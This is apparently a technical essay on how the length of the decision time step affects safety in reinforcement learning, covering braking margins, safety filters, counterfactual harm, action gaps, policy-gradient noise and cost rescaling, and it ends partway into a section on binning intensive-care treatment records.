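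Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. They also assume that the violation comes within H* steps. For a car, the time needed to stop gives an upper limit on H*. A car with a top speed of 20 m/s needs at most 2.5 s to stop, so the limit is 3 steps of 1 s, 25 steps of 0.1 s or 250 steps of 0.01 s.

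H* determines how large a penalty has to be. Thomas and colleagues treat a violation as permanent, with a reward of −C at every later step, and prove that the best policy always avoids irrecoverable states if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. An agent that enters an irrecoverable state might earn the highest reward for H* steps before the penalty starts, and by then discounting has shrunk the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99 per step, the car needs a penalty above 0.03 for 3 steps, 0.29 for 25 and 11.3 for 250. A designer who shortens the time step and leaves both γ and C unchanged could therefore make a fatal action attractive. If γ rises to about 0.999 when δ falls from 0.1 s to 0.01 s, the required penalty stays at 0.29.

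A shorter step still makes a violation harder to predict. The agent must predict more steps to cover the same amount of time, and errors in its model of the world accumulate over those steps. Thomas and colleagues tested a method that predicted 10 steps ahead in simulated walking and running tasks, where the violation was usually a fall. It produced fewer violations than several algorithms that learned without such a model, and it performed comparably.

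### What shrinks with the time step

The car's margin shrinks in proportion to δ because its speed and acceleration are limited. Some other effects of a step don't shrink in proportion to δ, which affects whether shorter steps help.

| Source of change | How its effect in one step depends on δ | δ = 1 s | δ = 0.1 s | δ = 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded rate: acceleration at 2 m/s² | Nearly proportional to δ | 26.25 m | 2.51 m | 0.25 m |
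| Diffusion noise: typical spread in position | Proportional to √δ | 1 m | 0.32 m | 0.10 m |
| Sudden hazard: chance that it occurs, at one per 1,000 s | Nearly proportional to δ | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Impulse action: loss of half the braking power | None | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |

Diffusion noise is the sum of many small independent disturbances, such as gusts of wind. They partly cancel, so the spread of their sum grows with the square root of time. If it is 1 m after one second, it is 0.1 m after 0.01 seconds, half the distance the car travels in that time. Over a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the noise is five times the distance travelled, and it matters more than the chosen action. In the usual model, the noise has no upper limit, so no safety margin can rule out a crash. The designer has to accept a small probability of violation or assume a bound on the noise.

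A shorter step lowers the probability that a sudden hazard, such as a tree falling onto the road just ahead, occurs in that step. But the tree is just as dangerous when it falls, and there are more steps in which it can fall. The risk per second therefore stays the same and adds up over long periods.

An impulse action takes effect at once. Suppose one command can switch off half the brakes for the rest of the drive. The stopping distance then doubles from 25 m to 50 m, and the car loses 25 m of margin whatever the time step. The command is fatal if the margin was below 25 m. If an action could only reduce the margin at a bounded rate, the designer could choose δ small enough that one wrong step wouldn't use it up. But shortening the step doesn't reduce the effect of an impulse action, such as a software agent's delete command, so the designer needs a larger margin or some way to block the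 action.

### What a delay adds

So far the car has responded instantly to each decision, but in practice sensors, computers and brakes all take time. Let L be the lag between a sensor reading and the brakes' response to it. If an obstacle appears just after a reading, the controller doesn't detect it until the next one, up to δ later. The total delay can then be as long as δ + L, so the controller must brake while the margin still covers that whole period.

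If the car may be accelerating during the delay, the margin it needs is

(1 + a/b) × (v(δ + L) + a(δ + L)²/2)

With L = 0.5 s, this comes to 40.3 m for δ = 1 s, 15.5 m for δ = 0.1 s and 13.1 m for δ = 0.01 s. No choice of δ can bring it below 12.8 m, because the lag remains. At δ = 0.01 s, the controller issues 100 commands a second, but each takes half a second to reach the brakes, so about 50 are still pending at any moment.

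The same relation gives the delay tolerance, which is m/v for a car that coasts during the delay, where m is the margin and v is the speed. A margin of 10 m at 20 m/s therefore allows a response delay of 0.5 seconds.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety at the company Mobileye (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017). The rules include this calculation in the distance they require between cars. They also fix a maximum response time. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to their logic, no real controller could follow the rules without time to respond. A car may do anything during the response time, so the rules assume the worst case, full acceleration. After that, the car must brake.

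For a response time T, the safe distance behind another car is

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this is negative, where v_f and b_f are the speed and the hardest braking of the car in front. If the thing in front is a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero. The safe distance for T = 1 s is then 51.25 m, the same as the outer edge of the fatal layer for a time step of 1 s. It makes no difference to the car whether it keeps accelerating because the next decision is a second away or because the brakes take a second to respond.

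If both cars drive at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives 26.25 m. But the rules only require the car behind to brake as hard as is comfortable. If that is 4 m/s², the safe distance grows to 56.5 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, sets out the case of two cars heading towards each other, where each needs room for its response time and its braking. With braking at 8 m/s² and T = 1 s, they need 102.5 m between them.

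The driving rules calculate a distance from a delay, whereas ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, defines the time available in a dangerous situation. Its *fault-tolerant time interval* is roughly the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism reacts. Suppose the accelerator sticks 100 m from the obstacle. If the hazardous event is the crash, the interval is 4.14 seconds, but the delay tolerance is only 2.65 seconds because the car needs the remaining time to stop. A safety mechanism that detected the fault and applied the brakes after three seconds would act within the interval but too late to prevent the crash.

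The standard covers a different kind of failure from the driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with flawless hardware and software can still crash if its program makes a bad driving decision. They also doubt that test drives can show that a program's decisions are safe. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours and want a rate a thousand times lower. Testing for that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving and would have to start again after every software change. This is their main argument for rules that an engineer can check without waiting for crashes.

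### Filters that correct one action at a time

If a single action can be fatal, one remedy is a *safety filter*, which checks every action before it takes effect. It leaves a safe action alone and replaces an unsafe one, often with the closest safe alternative. One early motivation was reinforcement learning on physical systems, such as data-centre cooling. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted critical constraints on such systems never to be violated.

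*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as safe if some policy can satisfy the constraints at every later step. The filter therefore takes the future into account even though it corrects only one action. If it checked only for a collision in the next step, it would let the car take the action that makes a collision unavoidable and would intervene only when braking could no longer help.

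Suppose the car is 35 m from the obstacle, with a margin of 10 m, and the driver wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². With δ = 1 s, the filter replaces this with braking at about 3.6 m/s², the closest action that leaves a margin of zero. With δ = 0.1 s, it allows three steps of acceleration, reduces the acceleration to about 1.2 m/s² in the fourth, and applies full braking from the fifth. In both cases the car stops exactly at the obstacle. With shorter steps, the filter can intervene later but must then do so more sharply.

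A car that stops with no margin has no protection against anything the filter left out. A 0.5-second lag in the brakes, for example, would cause a crash. The filter also takes time to compute its correction at every step, which adds to the lag.

A filter that checks safety only once per step can also miss a collision between checks. At 20 m/s and δ = 1 s, a car could be 10 m before a crossing lorry at one check and 10 m beyond it at the next, so both checks would pass even though the car had driven through the lorry. The constraint therefore has to hold throughout the step, and the state at the end has to be recoverable. For a fixed obstacle, the filter can ensure that the constraint holds throughout the step by keeping the car more than vδ/2 away at every check, because the car is never further than vδ/2 from its position at the check nearest in time. At 20 m/s, this extra distance is 10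 m for δ = 1 s and 0.1 m for δ = 0.01 s.

Errors in predicting a step also require extra room. Markgraf and colleagues model two of their test systems, a pendulum and a small drone, with the Euler method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. This method would predict that the accelerating car travels 20 m in one second instead of 21 m, so a filter that doesn't allow for this error would permit a fatal action near the boundary. The error in a single step is aδ²/2, which falls to 1 cm for δ = 0.1 s.

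Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways for an agent to learn with a filter. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent learns a possibly unsafe policy and the filter corrects it from outside. Or the filter can be the last stage of the policy, so that the learning algorithm takes its corrections into account directly. They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. For one class of algorithms, in which the policy is stochastic and the agent learns only the values of states, learning is also exactly the same in both.

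Both have a problem that the paper calls *action aliasing*. In the car with δ = 1 s, the filter turns acceleration, coasting and gentle braking all into braking at 3.6 m/s². The agent gets the same result for all three, so it can't learn that gentle braking was closer to safe. In a demonstration with the drone, an agent with the filter in its environment settled on an unsafe action, and even after the filter corrected it, the result was not the best safe action. The agent may not learn to avoid the fatal actions that the filter blocks, so removing the filter later would be risky.

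A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues tested this and two alternatives on the pendulum, the drone, a building's energy system and a navigation task. Without a remedy, algorithms with a deterministic policy often did better with the filter in the environment, and some runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. With the remedies, at least one version of the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment on every task, but putting the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For most designers, a filter in the environment with a penalty for corrections therefore seems the sensible place to start.

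### Who caused the crash?

A filter needs at least one safe action, and in traffic there may be none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it. A car surrounded by others on a motorway has no such action, because any of the others could drive into it. The driving rules therefore aim only to ensure that a car never causes an accident. If two cars come too close, both must respond as prescribed. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the party that failed to do so is responsible for a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) states that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules.

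The agent may therefore make no mistake in the step that crosses the point of no return. If a pedestrian runs into the road 20 m ahead of a car that needs 25 m to stop, the pedestrian's move makes the collision unavoidable, whatever the driver is doing at that moment.

Another way to assign blame is to ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm as the loss compared with a default action. Its example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients, with no treatment as the default. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, so survival rates alone can't reveal the difference in harm. The first treatment harms no one, but half of the patients killed by the second, or 10%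 of all patients, would have lived without treatment.

Vaskov and colleagues base their comparison with a safe default policy on this definition. Let G be the worst value of the safety function g, discounted over time, that the agent reaches after step t. Let G′ be the worst value that the default would have reached from the same state under the same chance events. Then

harm at step t = E[max(0, G − max(0, G′))]

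and the constraint requires that no state in a run has any harm. The comparison extends over all later steps, because a vehicle may take several steps to leave the viability kernel. It can therefore detect the kind of delayed damage that a comparison of immediate outcomes missed for the cart and pole.

In the car's run from 100 m with δ = 0.1 s, suppose the default is full braking and only the crash itself counts. Harm is then positive before each of the first 27 actions, because braking at any of those points would have prevented the crash, and zero afterwards. This makes the driver responsible for continuing to accelerate, but it doesn't single out one action. Doing so requires changing a single action and keeping the default for all the others. One step of acceleration followed by full braking causes a crash only if it is the 27th. With full braking as the reference policy, the performance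 difference lemma also assigns the whole risk to that step.

If g also measures the speed of impact, as in one of the experiments by Vaskov and colleagues, failing to brake after the 27th step still does some harm, because braking would have made the crash milder.

The constraint was tested on a simulated rover that had to drive through a U-shaped corridor without touching its sides. The friction of the ground varied between 0.3 and 1.0 from run to run, and the rover received only a noisy reading of it. Lower friction moves the point of no return farther from the obstacle. At 20 m/s, a vehicle whose braking is limited by friction needs about 68 m to stop at a friction of 0.3 and 20 m at 1.0. A policy that is safer than the default on average could still crash on slippery ground, so the constraint compares the two under the same friction.

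The rover chose its acceleration and steering every 0.5 seconds, for up to 100 steps. The default was to brake fully and steer towards the middle of the corridor. In training, this default would have failed from half of the starting states. Vaskov and colleagues then compared ten versions of the constraint from 20,000 random starts. The version that limited the probability of harm did best. Of the starts that the default handled safely, the rover trained with this version also handled 99% safely, compared with 93% to 98% for the other versions. It caused harm in 2% of cases, compared with 3% to 10% for the others.

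The advantage depended on the measure of harm. On the rover, a limit on the size of the harm led to harm in 5% of cases, no better than the 4% under an ordinary limit on the probability of a violation. In a second task, parking a lorry with a trailer, the limit on the size of harm did best, with harm in 11% of cases, compared with 17% under the limit on the probability of harm. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that the limit on the probability of harm was harder to learn in this task because zero harm required exactly the maximum braking, which a policy with random variation rarely chooses.

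How much blame the agent gets also depends on the default. In 1% to 3% of cases, the trained rovers avoided a violation that the default would not have avoided, so some states that seemed unrecoverable were recoverable. A default that could swerve might have avoided those violations too, and more of the crashes would then have counted as the agent's fault. The experiments also used a simulator that can replay exactly the same chance events, which isn't possible on a real road.

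## A simulated robot controlled at ever shorter time steps

Shorter steps gave the car's driver more chances to correct a mistake, but the driver already knew that braking was safe and accelerating was not. A robot that learns from experience has to find out which actions are safe by trying them, and this gets harder as each action has less effect.

### A fall made of small errors

Take a humanoid robot that stands still, cannot take a step, and keeps its centre of mass 1.1 m above the ground. Let x be the distance of the centre of mass in front of the ankles and v its forward speed. In a standard simplified model of balance, the linear inverted pendulum, the robot's fate depends on its *capture point*

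y = x + v/ω

where ω is about 3 per second at this height. The robot chooses p, the centre of the pressure under its feet, anywhere from the ankles (p = 0) to the toes (p = 10 cm). The capture point then moves at the speed ω(y − p), so the robot can stop a forward lean only by pressing on the ground in front of y. Once y exceeds 10 cm, there is no foot left in front of it. That is the point of no return.

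Suppose the capture point is at 4 cm and the controller wrongly keeps the pressure at the ankles. After t seconds y has grown to 4e^(3t) cm, and it passes 10 cm after 0.305 seconds. The fatal action is the fourth if δ = 0.1 s and the 31st if δ = 0.01 s. In the second case, the first action moves the capture point by 1.2 mm and the last by 3 mm. The controller repeats the same mistake, but each repetition moves the capture point farther because the robot is leaning further. Any one of these actions would have been harmless at the start, when 6 cm of margin remained.

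### The vanishing gap between actions

Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a) for each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. To see what a short step does to these estimates, let r(s, a) be the reward per second, γ the discount per second, and F(s, a) the rate at which action a changes the state. One step earns about r(s, a)δ and leads to the state s′ ≈ s + F(s, a)δ, so

Q(s, a) ≈ r(s, a)δ + γ^δ V(s′)

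If V is smooth, V(s′) ≈ V(s) + V′(s)F(s, a)δ. For a short step, γ^δ ≈ 1 + δ ln γ. Substituting both and dropping the terms in δ² gives

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δ[r(s, a) + V′(s)F(s, a) + V(s) ln γ]

The action appears only inside the brackets, so its influence shrinks in proportion to δ. In the limit, Q equals V for every action, so it no longer ranks them. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier prove this in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* and credit Baird (1994) with the informal argument.

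Whether the humanoid puts pressure at its toes or its ankles for one step changes the position of its capture point by 3.5 cm if δ = 0.1 s, 0.3 cm if δ = 0.01 s and 0.03 cm if δ = 0.001 s. Suppose each centimetre is worth one unit of value and the robot's estimate of each Q has an independent error of typically 0.5 units. The robot then almost never ranks the wrong action higher at the longest step, but it does so a third of the time at the middle one and 48% of the time at the shortest. Real estimates may be more reliable, because errors that the two actions share cancel out.

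The number of trials needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many trials. A robot that decides ten times as often collects at most ten times as many trials per second, so it still needs about ten times as long. The derivation also holds if r is a cost instead of a reward, so an agent that learns which actions are dangerous from a predicted cost has the same problem.

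Baird's remedy, *advantage updating*, is to learn the quantity in the brackets directly:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/δ

This keeps a useful size as δ shrinks. Tallec and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks by using one network for V and another for A, and they forced A to be zero for the action the policy would choose. They also had to make the learning rate proportional to δ. If the learning rate scales with a larger power of δ, the networks stop learning as δ approaches zero. If it scales with a smaller power, their parameters can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short time.

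They compared this method with standard deep Q-learning on five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to running on four legs, with steps from 0.05 s down to 0.0005 s and five runs per setting. The new method did reasonably well at every step size on the pendulum, a two-legged walker and the four-legged Ant. As the step shrank, the standard method got worse on Ant and on the running robot HalfCheetah, and became more erratic on the pendulum. It wasn't clear that the new method's performance on HalfCheetah was independent of step size, and the cart and pole results were too noisy to show any difference.

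In an environment with random disturbances, rescaling by 1/δ enlarges the noise along with the signal without adding information, and the variance of the learning updates typically grows as 1/δ.

### An exception at the point of no return

The derivation assumed that V is smooth, but Tallec and colleagues point out that it may not be. A pendulum that starts with enough momentum can swing straight up, while one with slightly less has to swing back and forth first. The best achievable value jumps between these two cases, so an action taken at the jump can matter however short it is.

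A point of no return can produce such a jump. If a fall gives the humanoid a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, then with optimal actions afterward, V* is 0 up to y = 10 cm and −1 beyond it. A fatal action therefore lowers the value by 1 at any δ. In principle, then, the actions whose gap does not vanish as δ shrinks are the ones that matter most for safety.

In practice the robot may still miss them. Only one action per fall is fatal, or one in 31 at δ = 0.01 s compared with one in four at δ = 0.1 s. A neural network also tends to turn a jump in value into a slope. If it spreads the jump over 2 cm, a step that moves the capture point by 3 mm seems to lower the value by 0.15 instead of 1, and a step of 0.3 mm seems to lower it by 0.015. While the robot still balances poorly, the value of its own policy has no jump to learn, because the robot will probably fall even with the capture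 point at 9 cm.

When time steps are short, an agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average can still miss that one action makes a disaster slightly more likely. In *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) prove that as decisions become more frequent, the distribution for each action approaches that of the policy as a whole. They propose a probabilistic version of the advantage, which improved control at high decision frequencies in simulated option trading.

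Researchers are still studying the problem. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) adds that an agent with short steps must also control how errors spread, because its estimates depend on one another across the T/δ stages of a T-second run. The paper looks for conditions under which regret, the reward lost while learning, still grows only logarithmically as decisions become more frequent.

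### Noise in policy gradients

*Policy gradient* methods can learn without ranking actions by Q. The agent chooses actions partly at random and shifts its policy towards the choices that preceded high returns. These methods also fail at short time steps, but for a different reason. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2021) gives a general proof of this failure.

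Suppose the agent draws action i as μ(sᵢ) + σεᵢ, where μ(sᵢ) is its preferred action and εᵢ is fresh random noise with variance 1. To find out whether it should shift all its actions upwards by a constant, it computes

G = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N)/σ × R

where R is the return of the run and N = T/δ is the number of decisions. If runs with unusually high actions also had high returns, G tends to be positive. But the sum of N independent terms has variance N. If the return still varies by at least c when the action noise is held fixed, because of gusts of wind for example, then

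variance of G ≥ Nc/σ² = Tc/(δσ²)

With T = 10 s and c = σ = 1, the bound is 100 for δ = 0.1 s, 1,000 for δ = 0.01 s and 10,000 for δ = 0.001 s. The true effect of the shift hardly changes, since pushing slightly harder for ten seconds does about the same thing at any δ. Each tenfold cut in δ therefore means the agent needs ten times as many runs for the same precision, and each run has ten times as many decisions. Common variance-reduction techniques help but probably don't remove the problem, since Park and colleagues still measured the growth in PPO, a widely used policy gradient method that includes several of them.

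Short steps also weaken exploration, because random moves tend to cancel out. In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent moves left or right at random for two seconds at a speed of 1 and earns a reward if it ends at least 1 away from its start. The chance of a reward works out to 62.5% with δ = 0.5 s, 4% with δ = 0.1 s and about one in a trillion with δ = 0.01 s. This makes a robot's exploration gentler, but the robot rarely experiences the effects of a sustained mistake. One remedy is to use noise that changes slowly, so that successive actions deviate in the same direction.

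Later work confirms that the difficulty affects more than one algorithm. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) lists numerical instability and much slower learning among the effects of small steps, and adds that drawing new random actions at high frequency produces irregular movements that real machines may not tolerate. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related error. Some algorithms consider only the average effect of a random policy, but a machine that draws one action per step departs from that average by an amount that depends on how often it draws.

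### Repeating an action, and stopping in time

If the problem comes from making too many independent decisions, the agent can make fewer. In *action repetition*, it chooses both an action and how long to hold it. The number of decisions then no longer depends on δ, and the variance stays bounded.

However, the agent can't respond while it repeats an action. Suppose the humanoid stands still with y and p both at 4 cm, and a push moves the capture point y to 9.5 cm. If p stays at 4 cm, y passes 10 cm after 29 milliseconds, which is the delay tolerance. An agent that has just started repeating an action for 50 milliseconds falls, even if its sensors registered the push immediately.

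Park and colleagues built a small test environment around this problem. At a random moment within one second, the state changes from "normal" to "alerted", and the agent must press a switch within x seconds. Pressing it too early or too late brings a large penalty and ends the run. To respond in time, an agent that fixes its durations in advance must keep each one to at most x, so it makes at least 1/x decisions and the variance of G is at least 1/x. The need to respond quickly therefore brings back the noise that repetition was meant to remove. With a delay tolerance of 10 milliseconds, the variance is at least 100.

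Their alternative, *safe action repetition*, replaces the duration with a distance. The agent chooses an action and a radius d, then repeats the action while the state stays within d of where it was at the decision. The agent checks the distance at every step δ, but makes a new decision only when the distance exceeds d. In the switch example, it decides twice, once at the start and once at the alert, and the variance is 2 however small x is.

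They tested the method on eight simulated tasks with three policy gradient algorithms and eight runs per setting.

| Simulated tasks | Standard δ | Shortest δ tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, HalfCheetah, double pendulum on a cart | 0.05 s | 0.002 s |
| Pendulum on a cart, Swimmer | 0.04 s | 0.002 s |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 0.02 s | 0.001 s |
| Hopper, Walker2d (one and two legs) | 0.008 s | 0.0005 s |

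The unmodified algorithms got worse as the step shrank, while safe action repetition mostly kept its performance and often did best at the shortest step. It also beat the method of Tallec and colleagues on most tasks, while making about 17.6 times fewer decisions on average at the shortest steps. When random pushes or motor noise disturbed the robots, it outperformed repetition with fixed durations on most tasks, often by a wide margin. Those fixed durations were at most 50 milliseconds, no longer than one standard step for Ant.

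In the pendulum task, the agent learned to choose a large radius when the pendulum moved slowly and a small one when it moved fast. As pushes became more frequent, the fixed-duration agent shortened all its actions, while the agent that chose a radius did not need to shrink it.

The agent learns the radius from reward alone, and despite the word "safe" in the method's name, nothing guarantees that the region inside the radius is free of danger. The distance is an average over all the numbers that describe the state, and Ant has 111 of them. If one of them jumps by ten times its usual variation, the average rises by only 0.09, well below the largest radius allowed, 0.5. An agent could then continue the same action through an emergency that only one sensor registered. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their distance may not suit images or incomplete observations, and advise practitioners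 to consider risk-averse methods for tasks such as driving.

### Costs and discounts counted in steps

Many safety limits count steps, and their meaning changes when the steps do. If a robot spends half a second in a forbidden zone at a cost of 1 per step, it pays 5 at δ = 0.1 s and 50 at δ = 0.01 s. Other settings change too:

| Setting left unchanged | δ = 0.1 s | δ = 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the zone under a budget of 25 cost steps | 2.5 s | 0.25 s |
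| Weight of a fall 5 s ahead, with γ = 0.99 per step | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Chance of a violation per second, with a limit of 0.1% per step | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An unchanged budget becomes ten times stricter, while an unchanged discount or risk limit becomes far more lenient. The designer can restore their original meaning by rescaling γ as before, setting the cost of each unsafe step to δ so that the total is in seconds, and lowering the risk limit to about 0.01% per step.

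The cost of a single event should not be multiplied by δ. A fall counts once however short the time step is, so its cost should stay at 1. If the designer scaled it too, ten falls at the shorter step would cost as much as one at the longer step. A budget of zero needs no rescaling, although more frequent checks will catch brief violations that less frequent ones missed.

Experimenters already rescale some of these quantities. When Park and colleagues cut δ from 0.008 s to 0.0005 s in Hopper, they lengthened the runs from 1,000 steps to 16,000, which kept every run at 8 seconds, and raised γ from 0.99 to about 0.9994. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) trained simulated legged robots at 3 to 20 decisions per second and set γ = 1 − δ/τ, where τ is a fixed time. This gives nearly the same discount per second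 at different decision rates as long as δ is much shorter than τ. If τ were 1 second, a reward one second away would have a weight of 0.36 at 20 decisions per second and 0.30 at 3.

Even after rescaling, the usual return gives the first reward full weight, although that reward arrives only at the end of the step. De Asis and Sutton propose to start discounting one step sooner, multiplying the first reward by γ^δ, the second by γ^(2δ) and so on. With a fixed δ, this multiplies every return by the same factor and changes no decision. The earlier discounting matters when the length of the steps varies, as on a robot with unreliable communication.

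They tested this on a simulated servo motor with average steps of 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds. Step lengths varied randomly, and one step in a hundred lasted about a second to simulate a connection failure. The corrected return never did worse than the uncorrected one over 100 runs per setting, with both versions well tuned, and its advantage grew with the average step. With their discount of 0.25 per second, the correction reduces the weight of a reward that follows a one-second step to a quarter. An action therefore gets less credit or blame for what happened during a long interruption. A fall at the end of that one-second interruption also counts for only a quarter, so a designer who wants every fall to count equally should limit falls separately.

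### The longest unsafe series

The metric that Eckel and colleagues proposed, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, also counts steps. It measures the longest unsafe series as a share of each run, takes the highest share in each batch of runs, and averages over batches. They computed it separately for each third of training and kept only the worst tenth of the values.

The tests covered five algorithms on seven tasks. In four of the tasks, the goal is to move a point close to the centre of a forbidden disc. On the hardest of these, CPO and WCSAC both spent 11% of their training steps in violation, but in the last third of training the metric was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. In a hopping task with a speed limit, TRPO-Lag had lower total costs than SAC-LB early in training, partly because its runs ended sooner. The short runs didn't distort the metric, which was higher for TRPO-Lag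 (0.85) than for SAC-LB (0.76).

Low values of the metric can also be misleading. On three of the disc tasks, TRPO-Lag had the lowest values late in training because it ignored the constraint and took the shortest path through the forbidden area. Its final policies had a cost of about 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading the metric together with the total cost.

The metric is a fraction of the run, so it stays the same at any δ if runs last equally long in seconds. A half-second violation in a five-second run gives 5/50 at δ = 0.1 s and 50/500 at δ = 0.01 s, both 0.1. If runs instead have a fixed length of 50 steps, as in the disc tasks, the same violation fills the entire run at δ = 0.01 s and gives 1. Shorter steps can also break up a series. If the robot leaves the zone for 20 milliseconds halfway through, a check every 0.1 seconds may miss the gap, while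 a check every 0.01 seconds splits the series in two and roughly halves the metric. A designer comparing step sizes should measure the series in seconds and ignore very short gaps.

### How often should a robot decide?

Shorter time steps make each action less dangerous but make its danger harder to learn. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) likewise says that frequent replanning limits the effect of a poor decision but adds decisions to each run and makes it harder to tell which of them mattered.

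In *Hold My Beer* (2025), a humanoid robot that had to keep its hand steady benefited from shorter time steps. It controlled its upper body 33, 50 or 100 times per second. After sudden pushes, the hand took 0.598, 0.338 and 0.167 seconds respectively to recover most of its steadiness, and its peak speed fell from 1.90 m/s at the lowest rate to 1.17 m/s at the highest. Recovery took 17 to 20 decisions at each rate, so the robot seems to have needed about the same number of corrections each time and to have finished sooner when it made them faster. The legs, however, walked stably at 50 decisions per second whatever the upper body did, and other rates sometimes made them walk worse.

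Other results suggest that the shortest possible step isn't always best. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that robots trained in simulation oscillated less on real hardware when the policy chose actions less often. With more time between commands, the joints settle before the next one, and the policy has fewer chances to react to a passing disturbance and amplify it. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) compared 15 and 60 actions per second in robots that imitate demonstrations. The higher rate improved one type of policy, but two others were much harder to train at that rate and moved with pronounced jitter. These policies don't learn from reward, so the vanishing gap can't be the only reason high rates are difficult.

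The right decision rate also depends on the robot's body. In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026), a learned policy guides a faster planner, and the designer sets how many times the planner runs per policy decision. When robots had to walk on legs alone, a bad setting often meant they never learned to step and stood still. The setting had little influence when the robots could also use wheels.

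*TARC* (2025) lets the agent choose how long to repeat an action and penalizes it for each new decision. A model car that had to drift and park settled at 4 to 10 decisions per second, depending on the longest repetition allowed, and kept a high reward. A four-legged robot could also decide less often at first without losing reward, but its performance collapsed when the penalty became too large.

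A designer can ease the conflict by letting the machine respond more often than the agent decides. The agent learns from fewer, longer actions, while a faster mechanism responds to unexpected events. Safe action repetition does this with its distance check. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, each action shapes a short stretch of the planned path. When the time between decisions rose from 32 to 128 milliseconds, the paper's method kept most of its performance, while the other methods lost considerably more.

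The faster mechanism still needs short time steps. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks safety at each decision, which guarantees safety between decisions only if the control rate is high enough and the system's motion is regular enough.

As with the lag in the car's brakes, acting at a higher rate doesn't shorten the delay between an observation and the response to it. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) divides the losses of a real-time agent into those from learning, those from not acting often enough, and those from acting on old observations. Extra processors can reduce the second kind by computing several actions at once, but the third remains. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea within one neural network, whose layers work simultaneously on successive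 observations. A network of ten layers that each take 5 milliseconds could issue an action every 5 milliseconds instead of every 50. But each observation still has to pass through all ten layers, so at either rate the actions would respond to the world as it was 50 milliseconds earlier, and the humanoid with 29 milliseconds to spare would fall.

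## Drug dosing in intensive care: how often a decision is made

A robot's designer sets δ before the robot acts, but in intensive care, researchers choose δ after doctors and nurses have acted, at irregular times. Letting a program experiment with doses on patients would be too dangerous, so researchers use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program learns a policy from records of past treatment. Most of the algorithms are designed for evenly spaced steps, so researchers divide each record into intervals of equal length, called bins, and summarize what happened in each. One action is then all the treatment that a patient received during one bin.

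Most work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, uses 4-hour bins. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) traces this practice to a 2018 paper known as the AI Clinician. The study of medical dead-ends also used 4-hour bins. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had regrouped their data in time. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated uneven gaps between visits as equal, and one modelled the uneven timing.

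### What a bin hides

Sun and Tang describe the treatment in each bin by two numbers, the total volume of intravenous fluid and the highest dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each number falls into one of five levels, which makes 25 possible actions. With δ = 4 h, the second-highest fluid level covers 1 to 2 litres. A litre and a half of fluid falls in that level whether it was given over 20 minutes or four hours, and a peak vasopressor dose that lasted five minutes sets the level for the whole bin.

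Averages also hide dangerous readings. Suppose a patient's blood glucose readings in one 4-hour bin are 12, 3.2, 9 and 8 mmol/L. Frost and colleagues count values above 10 as high and values below 3.9 as low. The mean is 8.05, which counts as neither, so the binned data show no sign of the high or the low reading.

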